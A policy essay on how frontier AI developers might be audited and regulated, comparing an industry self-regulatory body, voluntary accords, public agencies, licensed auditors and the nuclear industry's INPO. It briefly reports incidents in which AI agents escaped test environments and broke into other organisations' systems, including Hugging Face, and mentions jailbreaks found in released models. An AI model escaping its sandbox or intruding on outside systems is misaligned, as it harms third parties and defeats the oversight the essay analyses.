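4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement. It receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

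Large public companies use this structure for their accounts. Managers run controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits them, and all report to the board's audit committee. It is sensible to copy because a skipped safety test would have to get past several groups, at least one of which would not work for the company.

By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-source models and code, during a safety test.

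The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law or regulation, but committed to them regardless. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it imposes no new legal duties and contains no penalties.

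The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, whose chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. They agreed on the deadlines that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
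| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and check compliance with the accord |

A promise with a date is much easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a deadline it accepted in public. The commitment to hold the board meeting is weaker, because the companies only "aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

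However, the deadlines oddly require each company to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Those standards are also internal to each company, so auditors could assess the six companies against six different documents and find them all compliant. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

Auditor independence is another gap. The company hires the auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. A committee with independent members is better placed than a head of research to act on a bad report, but outsiders would learn of the report only if someone chose to publish it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. The question is a good one, though her firm sells AI audits, which gives her a commercial interest in an accreditation scheme.

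SAFA could fill both gaps by writing one standard for all six companies and certifying the people who check it. This is probably the best argument for building it now, because audits will happen anyway and the reports will be hard to compare without a common standard. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but warns that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

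### The body that already exists

The industry already has a safety organization. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks, funds research, and helps its members work with governments and academics. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

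These activities are useful, and some are hard to do without a trusted intermediary. A developer that discovers a new way around its safeguards can warn the others before attackers try it on them. But the Forum does not examine its members. It cannot demand a test log, rule that a company broke its framework or delay a release.

| | Frontier Model Forum | September accord | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
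| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Founded by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI; membership rules undecided |
| Testing | Publishes guidance and shares methods | Each company runs its own controls | Common standards for tests before release; might also test models itself |
| Outside auditors | Publishes guidance on outside assessment | Each company hires one | Would certify them |
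| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None announced |

The three companies that appear in every column have belonged to the Forum since it began, and they could have given it the power to certify auditors at any time. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another institution. A more charitable explanation for SAFA is that a body with only three founders can agree on stricter rules than one that also needs Meta's consent. SAFA's charter should show which explanation is better. If its members promise to open their records to an examiner, they will have gone well beyond the Forum.

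### What happened to earlier pledges

The White House has collected voluntary promises from AI companies before. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, and the number of signatories later grew to sixteen. The commitments included having insiders and outsiders test models before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a stolen model. Of the six companies in the 2026 accord, all but xAI took part.

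In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that had made the commitments. They broke each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that the company had met them. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

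A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise to protect its model weights. The company may have guarded them without saying so, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The scores therefore measure what an outsider could confirm two years after the promise. This is a serious weakness in a measure of compliance, but it makes the scores rather strong evidence about verification, because outsiders could not confirm roughly half of what the companies had pledged to a president.

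The next promises were more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, in February 2025. They promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities that would make them pause development. The grades measure the quality of the commitments, so even the company with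 the lowest score could have kept all of its commitments.

Both studies are now dated, since they cover documents and conduct from 2025 or earlier. The *AI Safety Index*, a broader scorecard published in December 2025, reached a similar result. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of experts to grade eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five some form of D. The Institute favours much stricter regulation, and letter grades from a panel involve more judgement than a checklist does. But hostility to the leading labs is unlikely to explain the ranking, because they came out on top.

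How the companies acted when a promise became hard to keep is more informative than any of these scores. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, then published one some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google denied it. They disagreed partly over whether an "experimental" version counted as a release, and nobody had the authority to decide. xAI missed its own May deadline for a final framework and published one in August.

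In April 2025, OpenAI changed its framework to reserve the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Anthropic's retreat was the most important because its promise had been the strongest. In 2023 it promised not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Billy Perrigo reported for Time in February 2026 that the company had replaced that promise with a more conditional one. It would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It would also publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and try to match or exceed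 its competitors' efforts.

Anthropic did not hide the change, and its objection to binding itself alone was coherent. But that objection is also a reason not to rely on promises that any one company can withdraw. It is the best argument for SAFA over separate frameworks, because a developer is more likely to accept a burdensome rule if its main rivals accept it at the same time. SAFA would still have to survive one of its three founders deciding that Meta, xAI or a Chinese competitor was moving ahead rapidly.

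### Publication and rivalry

Defenders of voluntary standards can fairly object that these studies have no control group. A 53% average might be a large improvement on what the companies would have done without the promises.

There is some evidence that publicity and rivalry influenced frontier AI developers. Soon after Anthropic published a framework, its two main competitors had one too. Google published its missing model card and xAI its overdue framework after people complained. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed embarrassing incidents involving their own models. Amodei's essay links to a redacted Anthropic risk report from August, so the company has published at least one of the reports it promised when it dropped the stronger commitment.

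Most of these successes are documents. A missing document is easy to notice and easy to produce, and being the only company without one is awkward. Publicity has less effect on internal decisions that outsiders cannot see. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security for months before the Hugging Face break-in. Company emails showed executives asking for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Reporters obtained the emails only after the damage. An examiner with access to the company might have read them in time for the checks to be added.

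Rivalry is also less dependable than publicity, because it can either strengthen or weaken safety commitments. It encouraged companies to publish frameworks when doing so helped their reputation and required little of them. It later gave OpenAI a reason to loosen its framework and Anthropic a reason to withdraw its central guarantee. Amodei now calls for slower progress across the industry, which he would probably not need to do if competition on safety had been enough.

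On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, a promise that would test SAFA's ability to verify compliance. A gap between product launches would be weak evidence of a slowdown, since a company can keep improving models that it doesn't release. SAFA could define a slowdown in terms an auditor could check, such as the computing power used for training over a quarter, and certify an auditor to check it. The auditor would need to see OpenAI's training records, but nothing in the published plans for SAFA would oblige the company to share them.

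## The case for checking by a public agency or by licensed auditors

A government agency with statutory power could order a developer to hand over its training records, whereas SAFA could only request them. Some critics of industry bodies therefore want a public agency to examine developers. Others prefer private auditors who are licensed by the government and have no ties to the industry's association.

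### Examination by a public agency

Graham Steele, who was responsible for financial institutions at the Treasury under President Biden, would let SROs do at most a small part of the work of regulating AI. His essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026), warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Elizabeth Wilkins is more critical of self-regulation. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) objects that AI companies warn about the dangers of their own technology and then ask for more room to regulate themselves. She wants workers and civil society to have a say.

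The argument is partly about who has the right to decide how much risk the public should bear. Engineers can estimate how much a model would help someone trying to build a biological weapon, but the acceptable level of risk is a political question, and an SRO's board doesn't answer to voters. Even an SRO with excellent examiners could enforce a threshold that most people would reject.

The 2008 financial crisis offers some support for this case. From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest independent American investment banks under a scheme that they had joined voluntarily and could leave. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended it in September 2008, after Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had collapsed, and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". The scheme covered only a few large firms, which makes it a much closer match for frontier AI than FINRA, with its 3,184 members.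 The episode is good evidence against letting firms opt out, but because the examiner was a public agency, it isn't evidence that a government examiner notices trouble that a private one would miss.

The most detailed proposal for an agency comes from Anthropic, one of the companies the agency would regulate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed badly. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release.

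The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, proposes rules for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. They would also certify every year that they had followed their own safety frameworks and publish a risk report at least every six months.

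They would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, work with the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would publish a review that included any disagreement with the developer's main conclusions. It could not reveal trade secrets, but the developer generally could not stop it from publishing criticism, including criticism of the company's conduct during the review. Google's auditors, by contrast, would read a fixed set of documents and report in confidence.

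The agency would read all this and look for violations. A developer would violate the law if it had not completed or published a required evaluation, or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access to do the job properly. It would also violate the law if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

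Anthropic's framework is looser than aviation regulation. The FAA has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, whereas the framework would not make a developer wait for a public agency to approve each model. An agency that keeps all the legal authority can still rely on the industry's judgement. The FAA depends heavily on the companies it regulates, because it authorizes some of their employees to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of that work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

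Anthropic's position has shifted since June. In October it pitched a draft bill to Congress. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An Anthropic spokesperson described the bill as the June proposals in legislative form, but the draft apparently drops the June provision that a missing evaluation was enough to hold up a developer's next release.

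Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that six weeks later Amodei went further and called for mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organizations they license, and for a government power to block training and internal use as well as releases. Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", because a single defecting company could put the public at risk. Anthropic was helping to plan SAFA at the time. The two positions are compatible if SAFA is a stopgap, but SAFA's founders have not described it as one. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which makes a bill more likely, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes.

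### Pay, speed and political control

Supporters of an SRO reply that an agency could not hire the people it needs. Thomas blames the government's inflexible rules on hiring, salaries and management. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, argues that existing government systems are badly suited to detecting the risks and to judging developers' precautions (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026).

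Britain is a partial counterexample. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (one method of getting past the model's safeguards on many kinds of request) and published the result. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, describes the case in a Fortune commentary, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026). A government can evidently assemble a team able to find serious flaws in a frontier model. Establishing who inside OpenAI saw a bad test result and what they did about it is a different job, but it requires investigators more than engineers on million-dollar pay.

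David Sacks argues that the regulator Amodei proposed would be too slow. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He expects long queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. But any body that must approve models before release can have a queue, including the one Hassabis proposed, which Sacks preferred to direct government control. Anthropic's June design avoids the queue by letting the agency act on reports after release, though the agency may then act too late.

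An agency's rules could also become outdated as models change. To address this, Anthropic proposes that the law require testing but let developers and their evaluators choose the tests. Developers could then adopt new tests without a new rule, but two developers could comply by using very different tests, and an outsider would struggle to compare them.

The objection that a public agency would be under political control is harder to answer. On 14 September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." Gadinis reads the post as a warning. He argues that after *Trump v. Slaughter*, an AI regulator would answer to the White House, as every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now does. A president could have it hold back a company he disliked or ignore a breach by one he favoured.

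The administration's conduct has not been reassuring. During the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* complained that even the administration did not seem to know what a developer had to do to get a model approved. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House also would not say who had seen its unpublished testing framework or when companies would start using it.

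Anthropic suggests several safeguards. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, and its emergency orders might lapse unless a court upheld them. It could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk, and it would have to treat equally capable models alike. These limits would help a company that the president wanted to punish, but they would do little to stop him from protecting a company he favored, because a court can't rule on a case that the agency never brings. They would also make the agency depend heavily on the outside evaluator. If the evaluator missed a danger, the agency might have no grounds to act even if its own staff could see it.

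A supervised SRO has the same problem, since the president could also dismiss the head of its supervisor. Gadinis makes this objection to the Treasury's plan. Still, an SRO's staff could go on examining developers and recording breaches after the supervisor had lost interest, while an agency's staff could not do that for long against their director's wishes. The SRO's advantage is modest, because it would still need the supervisor for the heaviest penalties.

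### Independent standards and outside auditors

Gadinis would keep the government out of the daily work. He points out that AI companies already govern themselves in some detail. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and in one of them it refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But no independent party checks that companies follow such procedures. Gadinis has little faith in charters and mission statements, because OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to restrain the company's chief executive and failed. He wants a written standard that frontier developers must meet and a corps of auditors to verify that each one does.

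Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* argues for auditors with a thought experiment about Walmart. If the law required Walmart to report its income but no auditors existed, the public could not tell whether the figure was accurate. California's largest AI developers have been in roughly this position since January, when the state began requiring them to publish their safety frameworks.

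Gadinis's precedent is accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and it remained a closed professional group for a quarter of a century. The SEC then refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. A reform in 2001 separated the board that wrote the standards from its industry funders. Board members began working full-time, left their old firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it has no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

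This is a good precedent for independence, but it took 28 years, and the club reformed to get something it wanted from a government agency. Accounting standards also matter because securities law requires public companies to publish audited accounts. Frontier developers would have to be under a similar obligation before an auditor could insist on seeing anything.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would make the private examiners compete. In their "regulatory markets", the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Each company must buy the services of one of these regulators. A regulator that found a more reliable way to test for biological risk could win customers with it, so the government would benefit from better methods without having to invent them. Amodei names regulatory markets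 as an alternative to testing by a government agency. A draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June has a similar structure. CAISI would license private auditors, and large frontier developers would have to hire them twice a year.

### California's register and Illinois's mandate

California has enacted part of this idea in SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. In an early version, private organizations would certify AI systems, and certification might protect a developer in a lawsuit (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB813*). By January 2026 the bill also included a state commission on AI standards and safety (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). The commission was still in the bill's title when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it for a July hearing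 (*SB 813*, 2026), but it was not in the heading of the version Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

The final law sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. A companion bill, AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone unregistered from conducting certain audits after that date. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) defines these audits as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Such audits examine procedures and provide little evidence about whether a model is safe enough.

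OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would give California its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Xinhua mentions neither a liability benefit for developers nor a duty to hire a verifier. Without either, a developer has little reason to invite an examination it might fail.

Illinois requires AI developers to undergo audits but has no licence, register or disciplinary board for the auditors, a gap that CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* criticizes. The large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written set of controls but have little experience with frontier models. Specialist evaluators understand the models, but many have research relationships with the developers they would audit, which the Illinois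 law forbids.

### Levels of assurance

Even a well-qualified auditor's clean report is hard to interpret unless readers know how much the auditor saw. One auditor might spend a week questioning a model through the same interface as paying customers. Another might spend three months with internal test logs and interview the staff who ran the tests. Both could truthfully report finding no breach.

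In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and his co-authors propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels to show what each audit can and cannot establish. The lowest, AAL-1, resembles the outside testing with limited access that companies already commission. The highest, AAL-4, would give enough assurance to support a treaty between governments that distrust each other. Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

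The scale would make it harder for a company to present a superficial audit as a thorough one. But the recommended baseline is modest, and a company that already invites outside testers might have to change very little. The proposal also depends on things that barely exist: many more auditors, credible oversight of them, incentives that apply to every frontier developer including those abroad, clear rules on liability, and research into making AI systems easier to audit. Anthropic also concedes that no mature group of independent evaluators exists yet, and an SRO would have to recruit from the same small pool.

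### Do these designs turn into SROs?

Thomas argues that the alternatives come to resemble a supervised SRO once their supporters fill in the details. The first alternative he considers is regulatory markets. As he describes them, a government-organized expert group sets the required outcomes and licenses auditors, whose approval a developer needs before it can deploy a model. To know whether the auditors' results are valid, the group must develop and run its own tests, which duplicates their work. Thomas thinks it would be simpler for an SRO to do the audits itself, or to keep outside auditors and have them check whether developers followed a required process.

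Thomas then considers "private governance", in which companies that join a government-certified private body receive protection from liability. If one member's safety lapse leads the government to decertify the body, every member loses the protection, so members have a reason to police each other. That pressure is weak in a body with two or three members. He would therefore require a minimum membership, and thinks the result is an SRO without the public rulemaking.

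His argument about private governance works well for frontier AI. If there are a dozen developers and each body needs at least five of them as members, no more than two bodies can exist, and quite likely only one will. His argument about regulatory markets is weaker, because a supervisor can check auditors without repeating everything they do. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects a selection of each accounting firm's audits. An AI supervisor could rerun a few of the auditors' tests, chosen without warning. It would need some capable testers, but fewer than the auditors employ.

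The main difference from an SRO is the industry's role. Thomas objected in April that SB 813 gave AI companies no direct role in setting standards, and so lost their expertise. For Steele and Gadinis, keeping the companies out is the purpose. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy go further in their article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They would separate standard-setting from evaluation and bar AI companies from funding the standards. Such a body could have the same powers, kind of staff and government supervisor as an SRO, but it wouldn't be self-regulatory, because the industry would neither run it nor fund its rules.

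The designs overlap on other features. Nearly all combine private expertise with some public authority. Payment also distinguishes them less than it seems to, since Anthropic suggests a common industry fund for evaluators and Thomas's later plan includes a levy on computing power. Either would make evaluators less financially dependent on the developers they examine.

Self-regulation can also move toward public oversight. The Cato Institute (2026) recounts how gaps in the securities industry's self-regulation led Congress to expand the SEC's authority in 1975. More of the industry's rules and disciplinary decisions came under federal review, and the SEC gained more power to change the rules or enforce the law directly. Thomas's design moved in the same direction between April and July. He makes a stronger case that private examiners need a public supervisor than that the industry should own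 the examiner.

The other lasting difference is that auditors compete, which changes how verification is likely to fail. If developers gain too much influence over an SRO, its examinations may become unreliable for every member at once. A lenient auditor makes only its own clients' audits unreliable, and a rival may expose it. But competing auditors have to attract customers, which may push them toward leniency, and an SRO with compulsory membership doesn't face that pressure.

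### Auditors chosen for leniency

A developer choosing between auditors may prefer the least demanding one, a practice Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". The usual cautionary example is the credit-rating agencies that banks paid to rate their securities before the 2008 crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares that arrangement to AI companies paying their own evaluators.

The small number of developers would make the temptation worse. If four auditors divided a dozen developers equally, each would have three clients and could lose a third of its income from the work if one left. Even an honest auditor in that position might hesitate over a doubtful test result.

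Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment would prevent developers from choosing lenient auditors. It would also remove much of what Hadfield and Clark wanted from a market, because auditors could no longer win customers by developing better methods. Auditors would compete for the government's rating instead, and the government would need enough expertise to judge whether an audit was rigorous or merely well written.

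| Position | Who sets standards | Who examines | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised SRO (Thomas's July plan) | The SRO; the supervisor can rewrite its rules | The SRO's staff | The SRO for lighter penalties, the supervisor for suspensions and large fines |
| Private industry body (SAFA, as planned) | SAFA | Auditors that SAFA certifies, and perhaps SAFA itself | Nobody, on the plans so far |
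| Public agency (Anthropic, June) | The law sets duties; developers write their own safety frameworks | Independent evaluators, and perhaps later the agency | The agency, directly or through the courts |
| Independent standards board (Gadinis) | A board separate from the industry | Outside auditors | Securities regulators, in the accounting precedent |
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | The government sets outcomes; private regulators choose methods | Competing private regulators with a government licence | The government, which can also withdraw a regulator's licence |
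| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state, through its AI laws and its criteria for verifiers | Verification organizations and registered auditors | The state, under its existing AI laws |
| Graded audits (*Frontier AI Auditing*) | Assurance levels define how thorough an audit must be | Independent auditors under outside oversight | Left to liability rules and incentives |

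## Whether a handful of powerful members can discipline one another

Any body that examines frontier developers will have very few companies to examine. A self-regulatory organization might have between five and twelve members. Three companies plan to found SAFA, six signed the September accord, and Thomas expects about a dozen members under his design. FINRA, by contrast, has 3,184 members, and the securities markets would keep working if it expelled almost any one of them. If a leading AI developer broke a rule, the AI organization would have to act against a company that helps write its rules and serves a large share of the industry's customers.

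### How small numbers could help

A self-regulatory organization with so few members can examine all of them. FINRA's risk-based examinations reach only about three in ten members a year. An AI body with 120 examiners and twelve members could keep ten examiners at each company all year, and they could check every major model before its release.

Competitors would also have reasons to report each other. Thomas argues that each rule burdens some developers more than others, so some company will always gain from its strict enforcement. Competitors are good at finding faults, too. In June, researchers at Amazon, which builds its own models, got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. But they could do that only because Anthropic had already released the model, and they couldn't have seen whether the company had skipped a test beforehand. Tips from competitors would therefore help least with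 the evidence that examiners find hardest to get.

A failure at one company can also hurt the others. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, although the flaw Amazon had found was in Anthropic's model. A developer that might lose part of a launch because of a competitor's mistake has a reason to want its competitors to be careful. But it can also gain from the mistake, since users of Anthropic's Fable 5 could switch to OpenAI or Google while the model was offline.

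### How small numbers could hurt

A member of a voluntary body can threaten to leave, and the threat is serious when there are only a few members. A voluntary version of FINRA could lose one broker with little effect, but if Google left SAFA, the remaining founders would be bound by rules that one of their main competitors could ignore, and they might soon leave too. Compulsory membership removes the option of resigning, but a large company can still ask the president or Congress to weaken the body.

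Members might also go easy on each other. A company that votes to punish a competitor's late safety report this year may need that competitor's vote next year. FINRA can find industry panellists with no connection to the firm in a case, because it has thousands of firms to draw on. In frontier AI, almost anyone from the industry who is qualified to judge OpenAI works for one of its competitors or used to work for OpenAI.

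Whether competitors report a breach or overlook it probably depends on how many of them have committed it. Companies gain by exposing a lone competitor that skips a test, but when most of them have skipped it, none wants to be the first to report it. The record of 2025 and 2026 looks more like the second case: Google published a model card late, OpenAI gave itself room to loosen its safeguards, and Anthropic dropped its central guarantee. There is no evidence that the companies agreed to tolerate any of this, though they wouldn't have needed an agreement to do so.

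Severe penalties are also harder to use on a company that many customers depend on. The June restrictions suggest that this is manageable for a new model. While Anthropic's two newest models were offline for over two weeks, customers could use older or competing ones. Withdrawing a model that has been part of thousands of businesses' products for a year would be much more disruptive. A body with few members would therefore do better to test models before release and to suspend a single model instead of the whole company.

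### The reactor operators

The closest precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear utilities inspect one another's plants. The utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down and soon after a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. Every utility with a commercial reactor joined, a little over fifty of them. INPO began with several times as many members as an AI body would have, but far fewer than FINRA.

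In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, tells the story of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The title describes the utilities' position after the accident at Three Mile Island. One company had run the plant, but the public and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became more suspicious of all of them, and another accident at the worst-run plant might have closed the best-run one. Federal law also ties the operators together financially. If the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance on the plant responsible, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute. The maximum contribution is currently more than $150 million per reactor.

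INPO sends a team of about twenty people to each plant for two weeks, roughly every two years. The team includes INPO staff and engineers and operators on loan from other utilities. They watch control-room crews at work, follow maintenance jobs, read records and interview staff, then discuss their findings with the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and keeps both the rating and the report confidential.

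The chief executives, who meet once a year, can see one another's ratings. In Rees's account, INPO's president showed them the results for each utility by name. An executive with a badly run plant had to sit with peers who knew he was endangering their businesses. Many of INPO's leaders had come from the US Navy's nuclear programme, which had a reputation for high standards and blunt criticism, and they expected the same of the utilities.

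A bad rating also costs a utility money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires its policyholders to belong to INPO. Membership is much less voluntary than it looks, since a utility that left would put its property insurance at risk.

Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed until the government stepped in. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the underlying problems. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room, and it ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then issued a scathing judgement of the company's management, and the chairman and president soon left. INPO's criticism may well have helped to remove them, but it had much more force once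 the NRC had closed the plant. Closing Peach Bottom was also feasible because it had only two of the country's roughly one hundred working reactors.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors improved greatly after 1979. The average reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year in 1980 and fewer than twice a year by the early 1990s. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Rees gives INPO much of the credit.

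He may be right, but these figures can't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO covered every American plant almost from the start, so there are no uninspected plants to compare them with. The NRC imposed many new requirements in the same years, and operators were learning from experience. Later, many utilities with only one or two reactors sold them to specialists. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram associated the opening of electricity markets and these sales with a 10% increase in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time out of service.

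Despite frequent inspections, INPO and the NRC also missed at least one very serious problem. In 2002, after both had inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years, workers repairing the reactor discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into its steel lid. Only a thin inner lining was still holding in the pressure.

INPO is good evidence that a fairly small group of companies can agree to let outsiders inspect them closely, and can keep doing so for more than four decades. It is weaker evidence about how much the inspections achieve. Because INPO doesn't publish its ratings, the public also can't tell whether it is gentler with its most powerful members.

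### What carries over to AI

The most important difference between frontier AI developers and INPO's nuclear utilities is competition. In INPO's first two decades, most utilities had a local monopoly, and state regulators usually let them recover the cost of safety work from their customers. A utility lost no business by lending its best engineer to a neighbour, whereas OpenAI would be lending an engineer to the company most likely to take its customers.

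A body like INPO can survive competition among its members. Since the late 1990s, companies selling power in competitive wholesale markets have bought almost half of America's reactors, and INPO still operates. But these companies joined a system that already existed, and they all sell an identical product, so a reactor owner can't skip an inspection to release a better product sooner.

Safety and profit also conflict less for nuclear plant operators than for AI developers. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing until it restarts, so maintenance that makes it safer often makes it more profitable. Some safety work helps AI developers commercially, because businesses don't want an agent that breaks into other companies' systems. But spending a month testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon mostly delays the release.

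Developers share some of the utilities' fear of one another's accidents, but a competitor's accident doesn't automatically cost them money. No federal law makes Google pay if one of OpenAI's models causes a disaster, and no dominant insurer requires developers to accept inspections. Congress or the insurers could change that. Until they do, a chief executive who received a poor rating in front of his competitors would be embarrassed, but might decide to tolerate the embarrassment.

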